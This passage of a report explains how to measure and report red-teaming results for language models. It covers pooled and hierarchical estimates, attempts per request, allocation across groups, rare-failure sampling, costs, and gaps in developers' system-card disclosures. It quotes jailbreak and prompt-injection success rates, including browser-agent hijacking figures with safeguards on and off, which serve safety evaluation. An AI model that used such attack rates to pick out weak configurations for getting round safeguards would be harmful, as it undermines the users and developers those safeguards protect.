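A *credible interval* contains the true rate with the stated probability if the starting distribution is right. The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the raw rate and the 10%, and the raw rate gets a third of the weight with ten attempts and five sixths with 100.

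Drawing the small group's estimate towards 10% makes sense because small groups often reach high rates by luck. A group with a true rate of 10% has a 7% chance of at least three successes in ten attempts. Among 50 such groups, three or four would show a raw rate of 30% or more, and a ranking by raw rate would put them at the top. With 100 attempts each, these groups would almost never reach 30%.

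The same calculation can hide a group that really is exceptional. If the small group's true rate were 30%, its pooled estimate would still average 16.7% over repeated tests of ten attempts. Even ten successes in ten attempts would give only 12 / 30, or 40%. The starting distribution puts 95% of groups between about 1% and 26%, so a rate of 30% is unlikely under it. That assumption is reasonable for one more category of fraud but not for a language that the developer left out of its safety training, because nothing suggests that such a language resembles the others.

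For a claim about the worst-affected group, the pooled estimate should always appear with the raw counts and the upper end of the interval, which can show what the pooling may have hidden. Testers can also pool only groups they have reason to think are alike, such as languages with similar amounts of training text, or make more attempts in the group that looks exceptional.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

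A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the average and spread of the groups' rates from all the groups together, so nobody has to choose the 2 and the 18 by hand. If the rates are close to one another, the model pulls each group's estimate strongly toward the average. If they are far apart, it leaves each estimate nearer the group's own data. The model still needs starting distributions for the average and the spread, and these matter most when there are few groups.

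The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a framework for hierarchical models. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) group repeated attempts by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain, with several language models attempting the same tasks. They argue that a "flat" analysis, which ignores these levels, tends to overstate effects. They recommend the hierarchical approach particularly for tests with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single task for an agent can cost hundreds of dollars. For conventional t-tests, which compare two averages, they suggest at least 20 to 30 data points per group as a rule of thumb.

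The output is a whole distribution for each quantity, which helps with decisions about thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues ask whether a score of 25.1% should alarm a developer when 24.9% would not. In the example above, the chance that the true rate exceeds 25% is about 12% for the small group and 65% for the large group. A developer could set a rule in advance, such as requiring at least 95% confidence that every group's true rate is below the threshold. Neither group would pass, even though the small group's pooled estimate is well under 25%.

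Luettgau and colleagues' claim that the approach suits datasets of any size needs qualifying, because the estimates it produces from very few data mostly reflect the starting assumptions. Their claim that full overlap between two credible intervals supports the conclusion that two quantities are equivalent also needs qualifying. Two groups with three successes in ten would both have an interval of 6–32%, even if one group's true rate were five times the other's. It is safer to calculate the distribution of the difference and check whether nearly all of it falls within a margin too small to matter.

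The method also takes more skill than making a table of rates. It approximates the distributions by drawing thousands of samples, and the analyst has to check that the samples have converged and that the model fits. Luettgau and colleagues propose comparing alternative models by how well they are expected to predict new data. The accompanying Python package, UK AISI's *HiBayES*, reads logs from Inspect, a common testing tool. AISI intends it for people who have already explored their data and understood the candidate models.

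### Grouping requests by meaning

These models need someone to specify which requests belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the groups from the text of the prompts. Its method turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups prompts with similar lists, and treats the number of groups as unknown. It assumes that all the prompts in a group have the same success probability, and it gives each group equal weight in the average, regardless of its size.

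Llewellyn and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, first checked whether 15 public test sets or parts of them contained such groups. On a scale where 0.5 means random scatter and 1 means strong grouping, all 15 scored above 0.6. They then tried the method on four sets of attacks from the scanner Garak and estimated that treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The method also predicted results for prompts left out of the fitting more accurately, with average errors 4–73% smaller.

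In one of the four tests, on control codes for computer terminals, the grouping changed the comparison between the two target models, Mamba and Pythia. The table gives the average success probability and its 95% interval.

| How the analysis groups the prompts | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| No groups | 31% (22–40%) | 21% (13–28%) |
| Groups found from meaning | 26% (24–28%) | 24% (24–24%) |
| Groups labelled by people | 20% (20–20%) | 23% (23–24%) |

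Mamba looks much more vulnerable without groups and slightly less vulnerable with the human labels. The responses are the same in every row, but the weight of each prompt changes. A large family of near-duplicate prompts dominates the ungrouped average and counts only once in the others. Whether it should count once depends on whether attackers would also send many versions of the same prompt.

The narrowing of the intervals is odd, because the method is meant to correct for having less information than the number of prompts suggests. It probably happened because the intervals describe the average over the groups in this test and do not account for other groups the test might have included. In NIST's terms, they are closer to intervals for benchmark accuracy than for generalized accuracy.

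The assumption of one success probability per group is also doubtful for red teaming. When Zhou and colleagues reworded harmful requests, many succeeded in some wordings and failed in others that meant the same. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting the probability vary between prompts within a group, but they haven't yet tested that version. Both models they tested had only 2.8 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current systems.

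### Predicting many attempts from a few

A hierarchical model can also predict the results of more attempts. Feng and colleagues used one for the predictions from 100 attempts to 1,000 described earlier. They give the average error as 1.7 points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction.

The *beta-binomial* model assumes that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that attempts at the same request are independent. The tester counts the successes for each request and finds the α and β that make the full set of counts most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts is then evidence that its success probability is low, but not necessarily zero.

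For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls in proportion to N^(−α). If n is the number of attempts already made, the prediction for a larger number N is

rate after N = 1 − (1 − rate after n) × (n / N)^α.

The beta distribution from the second section, with parameters 0.4 and 19.6, has an at-least-once rate of 52% after 100 attempts. The predicted rate after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.48 × 0.1^0.4, or about 81%, and the exact rate is 80%. A smaller α means that more requests have probabilities very close to zero, so the rate climbs more slowly.

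In simulations with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that 50 attempts per request gave estimates of α and β almost as good as those from 1,000. But the simulated requests came from a beta distribution, so the result can't show how well the method works for other distributions. Feng and colleagues also stress that the fitted values apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attack, target and judge. The method also counts the judge's random false alarms as successes and extrapolates them along with the real ones.

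A single beta distribution can give very inaccurate predictions when some requests are easy and the rest are nearly impossible. For example, if 10% of requests succeed half the time and the other 90% succeed once in 1,000 attempts on average, a beta distribution with the same mean and variance predicts that 25% of requests will succeed within 100 attempts and 35% within 1,000. The true shares are 19% and 67%. The beta distribution can't fit both groups, because after 100 attempts all the easy requests have succeeded but few of the hard ones have.

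Zhang and colleagues ran into this kind of failure in real data when they tried to extend their results for three models, each behind the same defence, from 100 attempts to 1,000. Because many requests had never succeeded, they modelled one group of requests as having a success probability of exactly zero and fitted a beta distribution to the rest. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

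| Model | Measured, 100 attempts | Fitted curve, 100 attempts | Fitted curve, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

For all three models, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is lower than the rate measured after 100, which is impossible. Zhang and colleagues rejected the predictions and drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. They attribute the poor fit to a split between requests that succeed on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely succeeds.

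That explanation can't be right for Gemma. Only 22 of its 10,000 attempts succeeded, spread over 15 requests, so no request can have succeeded more than eight times in 100. The curve's failure may be partly due to how they fitted it. They matched summary statistics, whereas Feng and colleagues find the most likely parameters from all the counts and use no separate group at zero. The failure is a good reason to check a beta curve before trusting it, but it doesn't show that Feng and colleagues' method would have failed on the same data.

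The attempts also have to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that in an early version of their experiment, one attack had sent the same text 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off. Each response looked normal, but the 100 attempts gave no more information than one. They now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts and reporting the typical result. A value far below 1 may mean that attempts were duplicated, although a defence that always sends the same refusal will also produce a low value.

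Testers can check an extrapolation before relying on it by fitting the curve to the first 20 attempts at each request and comparing its prediction for 100 attempts with the measured rate. Comparing the curve with the measurement it starts from does not test it, because the two agree by construction. A curve that passes the check may still be wrong for larger numbers of attempts, because 100 attempts usually cannot distinguish a request that can never succeed from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The proportion of each determines whether the at-least-once rate eventually levels off or keeps rising towards 100%.

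## What does it cost to measure each group separately?

A red team that can make 1,000 attempts could make one attempt at each of 1,000 requests, ten at each of 100 requests, or 100 in each of ten deployment contexts. The choice greatly affects how much testers learn about the average rate, each request and each context.

### More requests or more attempts

For n requests with K attempts at each, the earlier formula gives the variance of the measured rate as (between-request variance) / n + (average within-request variance) / (nK). Adding requests shrinks both terms, but adding attempts per request shrinks only the second.

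If the mean rate is 10%, the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the intra-cluster correlation is 0.5, half of that variance is between requests and half is within them.

| | 1,000 requests, one attempt each | 100 requests, ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Between-request term | 0.045 / 1,000 | 0.045 / 100 |
| Within-request term | 0.045 / 1,000 | 0.045 / 1,000 |
| Standard error | 0.95 points | 2.2 points |
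| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 182 |

The last row comes from the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × intra-cluster correlation.

With ten attempts per cluster and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so a nominal sample of 1,000 has an effective size of about 182. Even a low correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1 leave an effective sample of 29% of the nominal size.

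Trying 1,000 requests once each is clearly better for measuring the average, but it can't show which requests succeed reliably. About 100 will succeed, and any one of those may have succeeded by luck. If one request succeeds in all ten of ten attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success probability is above 69%.

Testers can compromise by trying 1,000 requests once and then retrying each of the 100 or so successful ones nine times. This takes about 1,900 responses, compared with 10,000 for trying every request ten times. It misses requests that can succeed but failed on the first attempt. Testers should estimate reliability from the nine new attempts alone, because they chose these requests for having succeeded on the first.

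So far, this assumes that a new request costs nothing. If an expert has to write each one, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

K = √[ (cost of a request / cost of an attempt) × (within-request variance / between-request variance) ].

With the variances above, if a request costs as much as 25 attempts, the best K is 5. A budget of 3,000 attempts would cover 115 requests tried once (a standard error of 2.8 points), 100 tried five times (2.3 points) or 85 tried ten times (2.4 points). Near the best value, the exact number of attempts per request makes little difference.

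Repeating each question helps less and less. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, attempting each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third. Four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar pattern in data on people labelling emotions. Spreading a fixed number of labels over more items beat collecting more labels per item at all 15 budget settings, although the paper warns against treating this as a universal rule.

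### Why more prompts can't replace more testers

If the rate is meant to describe testers in general, and T of them took part, the variance has a third term:

(between-tester variance) / T.

Suppose that testers' own success rates have a standard deviation of five points around the 10% mean, and that five testers divide the 1,000 requests among themselves. Differences between testers alone give a standard error of 5 / √5, or 2.2 points, and the total standard error is about 2.4. Ten times as many requests would lower the total only to 2.3. Dividing the original 1,000 requests among ten testers instead would lower it to 1.8.

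The term disappears if the claim is only about those five people, but few readers of a safety report will care only about them. An automated exercise often has a single attacking model, so T is 1. Running it for longer can't show how much another attacker's success rate would differ.

The closest evidence on how many testers this would require comes from research on people who rate responses. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reanalysed the DICES chatbot conversations, among other data. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across conversations, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on one measure, and few red teams have even 40 testers.

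### The price of a clean result

If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent attempts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they all pass, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, roughly 3 / n. The bound depends heavily on how testers divided the attempts among groups.

| 1,000 attempts with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
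| 1,000 requests, one attempt each | 0.3% |
| 100 requests, ten attempts each, correlation 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 100 requests, ten attempts each, always with the same outcome | 3.0% |
| Ten contexts, 100 independent attempts each | 3.0% in each context |
| The same ten contexts, with bounds that must all hold together | 5.2% in each context |

(These bounds are one-sided. The 3.6% that Zhang and colleagues used for 100 attempts is the upper end of a two-sided interval.)

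The 1.0% assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution. Kaur recommends modelling the clustering this way because an effective sample size isn't a count of real trials. Putting the effective sample size of 182 into the formula for independent attempts would give 1.6%. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, since every outcome is the same. They have to take it from an earlier test or assume the worst case, which gives 3.0%.

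For ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, whatever the results, testers can calculate each one at 99.5% confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.3% in every context would take 10,000 attempts for separate bounds and about 17,700 for joint ones. Most of the extra attempts therefore come from splitting the sample, and the joint guarantee less than doubles the number needed. Adding contexts only slightly increases the attempts needed per context for the joint guarantee. With 100 attempts in each of 100 contexts, the joint bound would be 7.3%.

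### Certifying one model and comparing two

Kaur calculates how many independent requests a test needs to limit *false certification* and how many it needs for adequate *power*. False certification means that a system with an unacceptable failure rate happens to produce no failures. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference.

| Purpose | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| False certification below 5% when the true rate is 1% | 299 |
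| False certification below 5% when the true rate is 0.1% | 2,995 |
| False certification below 5% when the true rate is 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 80% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 per model |

The last figure is for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would need 4,670 requests per model. A test using AdvBench's 520 requests would have only a 23% chance of detecting the same improvement. A developer who wanted 80% power in each of ten groups would need 36,790 requests per model.

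Requiring zero failures in 299 attempts can reject acceptable systems. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the unacceptable rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once and being rejected. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes thousands of attempts.

Kaur, the sole author of this July 2026 preprint, works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research arm. Anyone can check the sample sizes, which follow from standard formulas, but the harm rates are assumptions that Kaur calls "defensible rather than authoritative". The required sample size depends heavily on these rates. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 1,820 requests per model, and detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 37,000.

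Giving both models the same requests is probably the easiest way to reduce these numbers. If the two models' outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the 3,679 requests would fall to about 1,940. The reduction would be smaller if random variation between attempts weakened the correlation.

Miller's planning formula for such a paired test, again with 80% power but two-sided, is

n = 7.85 × (variance of the paired difference) / (smallest difference worth detecting)².

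In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, based on a variance of 1/9. That variance comes from the slip mentioned in the previous section. The example's assumptions give a variance of 1/12, which reduces the number to 727 questions.

### When a hundred messages are one trial

Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because the messages aren't independent. The expert adapts each one to the previous reply, so if the opening idea was poor, most of the later messages may share its weakness. A second trial uses a different tester, or a different random seed for an attacking model, and carries nothing over from the first.

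Measuring a success rate with adaptive testing takes a lot of work. If five campaigns all fail, we can say with 95% confidence only that a campaign's chance of success is below 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 campaigns, all of them failures. If each took a specialist two days, testing a single group would take 118 working days.

One campaign can still provide strong evidence if it separates acceptable systems from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one. A fixed list would need about 4,400 requests without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

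If the procedure also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, even five failed campaigns in a row would shift the odds less than eightfold. These rates are invented for illustration. Measuring the real ones would take repeated campaigns against a model known to be unsafe and another known to be acceptable, which would add to the cost.

### Dividing attempts between groups

Testers get the most precise overall average by giving each group attempts in proportion to its share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. This is *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. The table applies it to model X from the earlier example, which fails on 1% of fraud requests and 20% of hacking requests. Fraud makes up 90% of the harmful requests the model receives.

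| Division of 1,000 attempts | Fraud / hacking attempts | Standard error, overall | Standard error, fraud | Standard error, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By share of use | 900 / 100 | 0.50 points | 0.33 points | 4.0 points |
| Neyman allocation | 691 / 309 | 0.41 points | 0.38 points | 2.3 points |
| Equal | 500 / 500 | 0.44 points | 0.44 points | 1.8 points |

Equal division estimates the average almost as well as Neyman allocation, and it gives the best estimate for hacking, the smaller and more dangerous group. Testers also don't need to know the failure rates beforehand.

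Neyman allocation requires an estimate of each group's standard deviation, so testers need a pilot study, and a small one can be badly misleading. In a group that fails 2% of the time, ten pilot attempts have an 82% chance of producing no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and allocating attempts based on that estimate would end testing of the group.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) tested several rules on simulated data and on a classifier's mistakes in labelling real online comments. Both tests used five groups and budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels. The table gives the average squared error in the overall rate, divided by its value under ideal Neyman allocation.

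| Rule | Simulated yes-or-no errors | Errors on real comments |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1.4–1.5 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Pilot, then a fixed division | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Always sample the group with the largest estimated benefit | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |
| TS-Neyman | 1.0–1.1 | 0.9–1.1 |

On the real comments, the pilot rule's relative error rose from 1.3 with 100 labels to 15.7 with 2,000. This is probably because ideal allocation improves with a larger budget, while the estimate for a group neglected after the pilot never does. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result that noise in a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than equal division.

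TS-Neyman avoids this problem by keeping a range of plausible variances for each group. Before each new label, it draws one value at random from each range and samples the group where another label would help most if those values were true. A group with few labels has a wide range, so some draws will be high enough for the method to sample it again. The method cut the squared error on real comments by roughly 7–14% compared with equal division. The gain is modest for a procedure that needs each result before choosing the next attempt, especially if people judge the responses in weekly batches.

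Morikawa and colleagues also warn that optimising one average can leave little of the budget for small or low-variance groups that matter for safety. They recommend setting minimum quotas, specifying measures for each group in advance, and publishing how many labels each group received. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing the abilities of Chinese language models, samples 5% of each group as a pilot and then samples less from groups where a model's results hardly vary. That saves money on arithmetic questions a model always gets right. In red teaming, quotas would matter because a group with no failures in the pilot could still contain the rare failure that testers most need to find.

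A weaker model's answers can replace the pilot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a weaker model answer every question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers varied in meaning. They then used the groups to choose which of a stronger model's answers to label. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, this reduced the number of labels needed for the same precision by an average of 22.9%. The reduction may not carry over to red teaming, where a weaker model's refusals can poorly predict a stronger model's, as with Qwen3 VL and Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent competition.

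Testers can also reduce the number of human reviews by concentrating them where a model judge is unreliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) compares reviewing the same share of responses everywhere with reviewing more of them where the model predicts human ratings poorly. The second approach needed up to 12.9% fewer human reviews. Partial pooling needs no new data, but it can't replace attempts in a group that may differ from the others.

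### Searching for very rare failures

Measuring the success rate of a request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts takes a lot of work with any of these methods. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured success rates directly. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to each of five small models that anyone can download. They repeated each request 10,000 times per model, which produced about 3.1 million responses from each one.

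When the models always picked the most likely next word, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3 7B to 0.3%. With random sampling and 10,000 attempts per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo-3 to 17.9%. A model judge decided which responses were harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would count 63% of requests as successful attacks even if the model never gave a harmful response. Olmo-3's 17.9% suggests that this judge made fewer errors than that on most requests, but some of the successes could still be false alarms.

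Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to reduce the number of responses needed. They draw responses from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the original was a hundredth as likely as the copy to produce a harmful response, that response counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched direct measurement with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

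The saving depends on the altered copy failing in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the copy seldom produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, the few examples found get very large weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. A test on the copy might therefore find many more failures and still give the wrong rate for the original.

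*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model rather than an altered copy. It shifts effort towards partly written responses that seem to be heading for a failure. Angell and colleagues' method and this one both use the model's internal workings, so outside testers can't apply them to a model they reach only through an API.

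Predicting the at-least-once rate from a smaller test needs no such access. Feng and colleagues found that their average error in predicting the rate after 1,000 attempts fell from 2.3 points to 1.3 when they raised the measured attempts per request from 50 to 200. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the error only from 1.7 points to 2.1, and cutting it to 40 raised it to 2.9. Dividing the same total number of attempts unevenly between requests made predictions worse. This method requires much less testing, but it depends on the beta distribution fitting the requests, which it sometimes doesn't.

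### Hours and money

People are usually the most expensive part of a red-teaming exercise. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), annotators took an average of 239 seconds to rate a long answer to a medical question as a whole and 460 seconds to rate it in detail. At those speeds, one person would need 66 or 128 hours to rate 1,000 responses. Ten groups of 1,000 would take ten times as long, not counting the time for someone else to check the ratings. Refusals are much quicker to judge, so a well-defended system would take less time.

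Rating three sentences per answer in detail took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results correlated strongly with ratings of six sentences. This shortcut is risky for a red team because it could miss the one dangerous sentence in an answer.

Attackers cost money too. Most of the workers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise earned $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. At that pay, 3,679 conversations with each of two models would cost about $11,000 to $14,000, and ten groups of that size would cost $110,000 to $140,000. Specialists would charge far more. These figures also exclude recruitment, judging and the extra conversations needed because one worker's conversations aren't independent.

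Automated testing replaces wages with computing costs. *N-GLARE* (2025) calculates these from the output of three models (an attacker, a target and a judge), multiplied by the number of turns and attacks. It claims to cut the cost at least a hundredfold, while preserving the ranking of models, by examining a model's internal states on recorded attacks without generating new responses. The ranking would help a developer choose between versions, but it doesn't give the failure rate in any group.

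Agents are costly to test even without human attackers. At $200 a task, within the range Luettgau and colleagues gave, the 299 attempts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would cost about $60,000 in one context and $600,000 in ten.

### False alarms from many groups

In the earlier example of 50 acceptable groups, each with a 5% chance of being flagged by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 50, which lowers the threshold for flagging each group to 0.1%. Keeping the same power then takes about 2.5 times as many attempts in every group.

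Retesting only the flagged groups takes far fewer attempts. Suppose 49 groups have an acceptable failure rate of 2% and one has a rate of 10%. Testers make 100 independent attempts in each group and flag any with at least five failures. They will flag the bad group 98% of the time, along with an average of 2.5 good ones. If they then make 100 fresh attempts in each flagged group and apply the same rule, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.13, and the bad group still has a 95% chance of being flagged both times. The second round adds only about 350 attempts to the original 5,000.

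So the objection justifies waiting for more than one round before announcing a problem, but it is a weak reason to avoid looking at groups separately. A false alarm takes a hundred more attempts to rule out, whereas a group that nobody examined can go on failing after release.

A developer who commits to releasing a system only if every group passes doesn't need the correction. If the system fails more than 3% of the time in one of ten contexts, it has less than a 5% chance of getting through 100 attempts there without a failure, and good results in the other nine don't change that. But this rule again makes it hard for good systems to pass. One that failed 0.1% of the time in every context would have only a 37% chance of passing in all ten.

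Naming a few priority groups in advance limits both problems. With 6,000 independent attempts and 40 groups, an equal split gives each group 150 attempts, and finding no failures in a group puts an upper bound of 2% on its failure rate. If testers instead give 1,000 attempts to each of three priority groups and find no failures, the bound for those groups falls to 0.3%. The other 37 groups get about 81 attempts each, which raises their bound to 3.6%. Testers should choose the priority groups by how much harm a failure would do, because a small pilot provides little information about rare failures.

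Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the rates a test should detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule before any release decision. This costs almost nothing and stops a developer from choosing the groups after seeing the results. It can also limit testers to what they expected to find. Anthropic's crowdworkers never asked for a malicious program, so a plan based on their attacks would probably have left out such requests. Reserving perhaps a tenth of the budget would let testers investigate unexpected findings, as long as they confirm each one with fresh attempts and report it separately from the planned comparisons.

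## What do published red-teaming results disclose?

Outsiders can apply these methods to a developer's results only if the developer publishes more than a percentage. Most developers report their red teaming in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and known risks. Recent cards contain far more than a percentage, but usually not enough for a reader to tell where the variation comes from.

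### What current reports break down

The table compares documents from three developers with two from government institutes: CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and the ten-language test led by Singapore. Several results concern *prompt injection*, the use of planted text to hijack an agent.

The first column describes OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The second describes results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Gemini 3 column relies on a comparison of system cards by the news site VentureBeat. A question mark means that a search didn't find the detail, although it may exist.

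| Detail | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Ten-language test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request category | Biology, violence, cybersecurity | ? | ? | Hacking separate | Five categories |
| Number of attempts | 1, 10 and 15 | 15 | No | ? | One run only |
| Type of tester | Partly | Outside firm's test separate | ? | Public jailbreaks only | Fixed prompts only |
| Language | ? | ? | ? | ? | Ten languages |
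| Product surface | Three kinds of agent, averaged | Browser separate | No | One set-up | One set-up |
| Counts | Some, such as 1,810 attacks | 129 browser scenarios | ? | 30 hacking requests | 699 English prompts |
| 95% intervals | For fixed jailbreak prompts | ? | ? | ? | ? |

According to VentureBeat, Google compared Gemini 3's resistance to prompt injection with that of earlier models but gave no absolute attack success rates by surface. Halving a rate could mean a fall from 60% to 30% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, so a relative improvement is little help in judging the remaining risk. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google named tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results. He found the same omission several times in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, despite its 150 pages. Gemini 3 dates from November 2025, so these accounts are weak evidence of what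 Google publishes now.

OpenAI gives refusal rates with 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It also tested Astra against adaptive attackers with different numbers of attempts, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. The model's score is therefore 100% minus the rate at which at least one attempt succeeded.

Attacking models wrote the fixed prompts after being instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the earlier models' scores, so the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol partly reflects how the prompts were chosen. The intervals don't account for this bias. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, and a separate rate for that half would better test whether Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

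OpenAI also announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. If the 91.5% came from 183 refusals in 200 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 87% and 95%. With 1,830 refusals in 2,000 attempts, the range would be 90–93%. The gap between Astra and Sol is too large for this uncertainty to matter much, but a reader comparing Astra with its successor would need to know the number of attempts.

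OpenAI gives less detail about outside testing. Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra, and OpenAI reports in a single sentence that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. Those criteria covered how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocked and how far it weakened the model's abilities. If each firm's work counts as one independent campaign, four failures give an upper bound of 53% on a campaign's chance of success, however many messages the firms sent.

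OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI says it then implemented mitigations. Its internal testers could often see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies. The outside firms learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but OpenAI doesn't describe them as having the same access. Results by type of tester, with the number of campaigns or hours, would help readers judge how much the extra access mattered. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing used 200,000 hours of processor time, but readers can't convert that into a number of attempts.

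Results from the nonprofit SecureBio are reported separately. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. When it tested Sol, SecureBio noted that responses other than refusals can vary a lot in risk, so these figures don't show how risky Astra's responses to the other 17.1% were.

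### The same test with different figures

Publishing success rates for several numbers of attempts lets readers detect variation that a single rate would hide. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, whose strongest prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every target had the same 4.7% chance and the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Either some targets were much harder than others or later attempts mostly repeated earlier ones. Readers would need a record of which attack each attempt used to tell which explanation is right.

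Without such a record, figures that look comparable may not be. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5. The Decoder attributes the Opus 5 figure to a Gray Swan test. OpenAI also used Gray Swan's attacks and 15 attempts, but reports 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different tests, so they do not show that Astra is about four times as vulnerable. Sol's results on the two tests differ by seven points, perhaps because the attacks or the version of Sol differed. Astra might score about 6.3% on Opus 5's test, but this is a guess that assumes whatever caused Sol's difference changed every rate by the same factor. If both developers had published codes for the attacks and the configurations, readers could compare the models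 directly on the attacks used in both tests.

Configuration alone can greatly change a result. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* takes its headline figure from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8. That figure is the rate per attempt with the model's reasoning on and its safeguards off. Turning safeguards on reduced the rate to 0.5%. With safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios if they are independent. All three figures are correct, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 31.5% figure. A safety claim that cites the zero needs to state which configuration produced it.

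Disclosure practice is also changing quickly. According to VentureBeat, in April 2026 OpenAI reported prompt-injection results for GPT-5.5 on only one surface, using attacks it already knew. By September, its results for Astra covered coding, tool use and computer use.

### Nine disclosures and one complete count

Kaur reviewed nine documents on model safety from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the newest from May 2025. They gave exact numbers of both failures and trials for only one result on a yes-or-no measure of harm. None described how results depended on one another, such as how much responses to the same prompt tended to agree. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately, so nobody can yet check how Kaur counted. The review appeared in July 2026 but covers none of the cards in the table.

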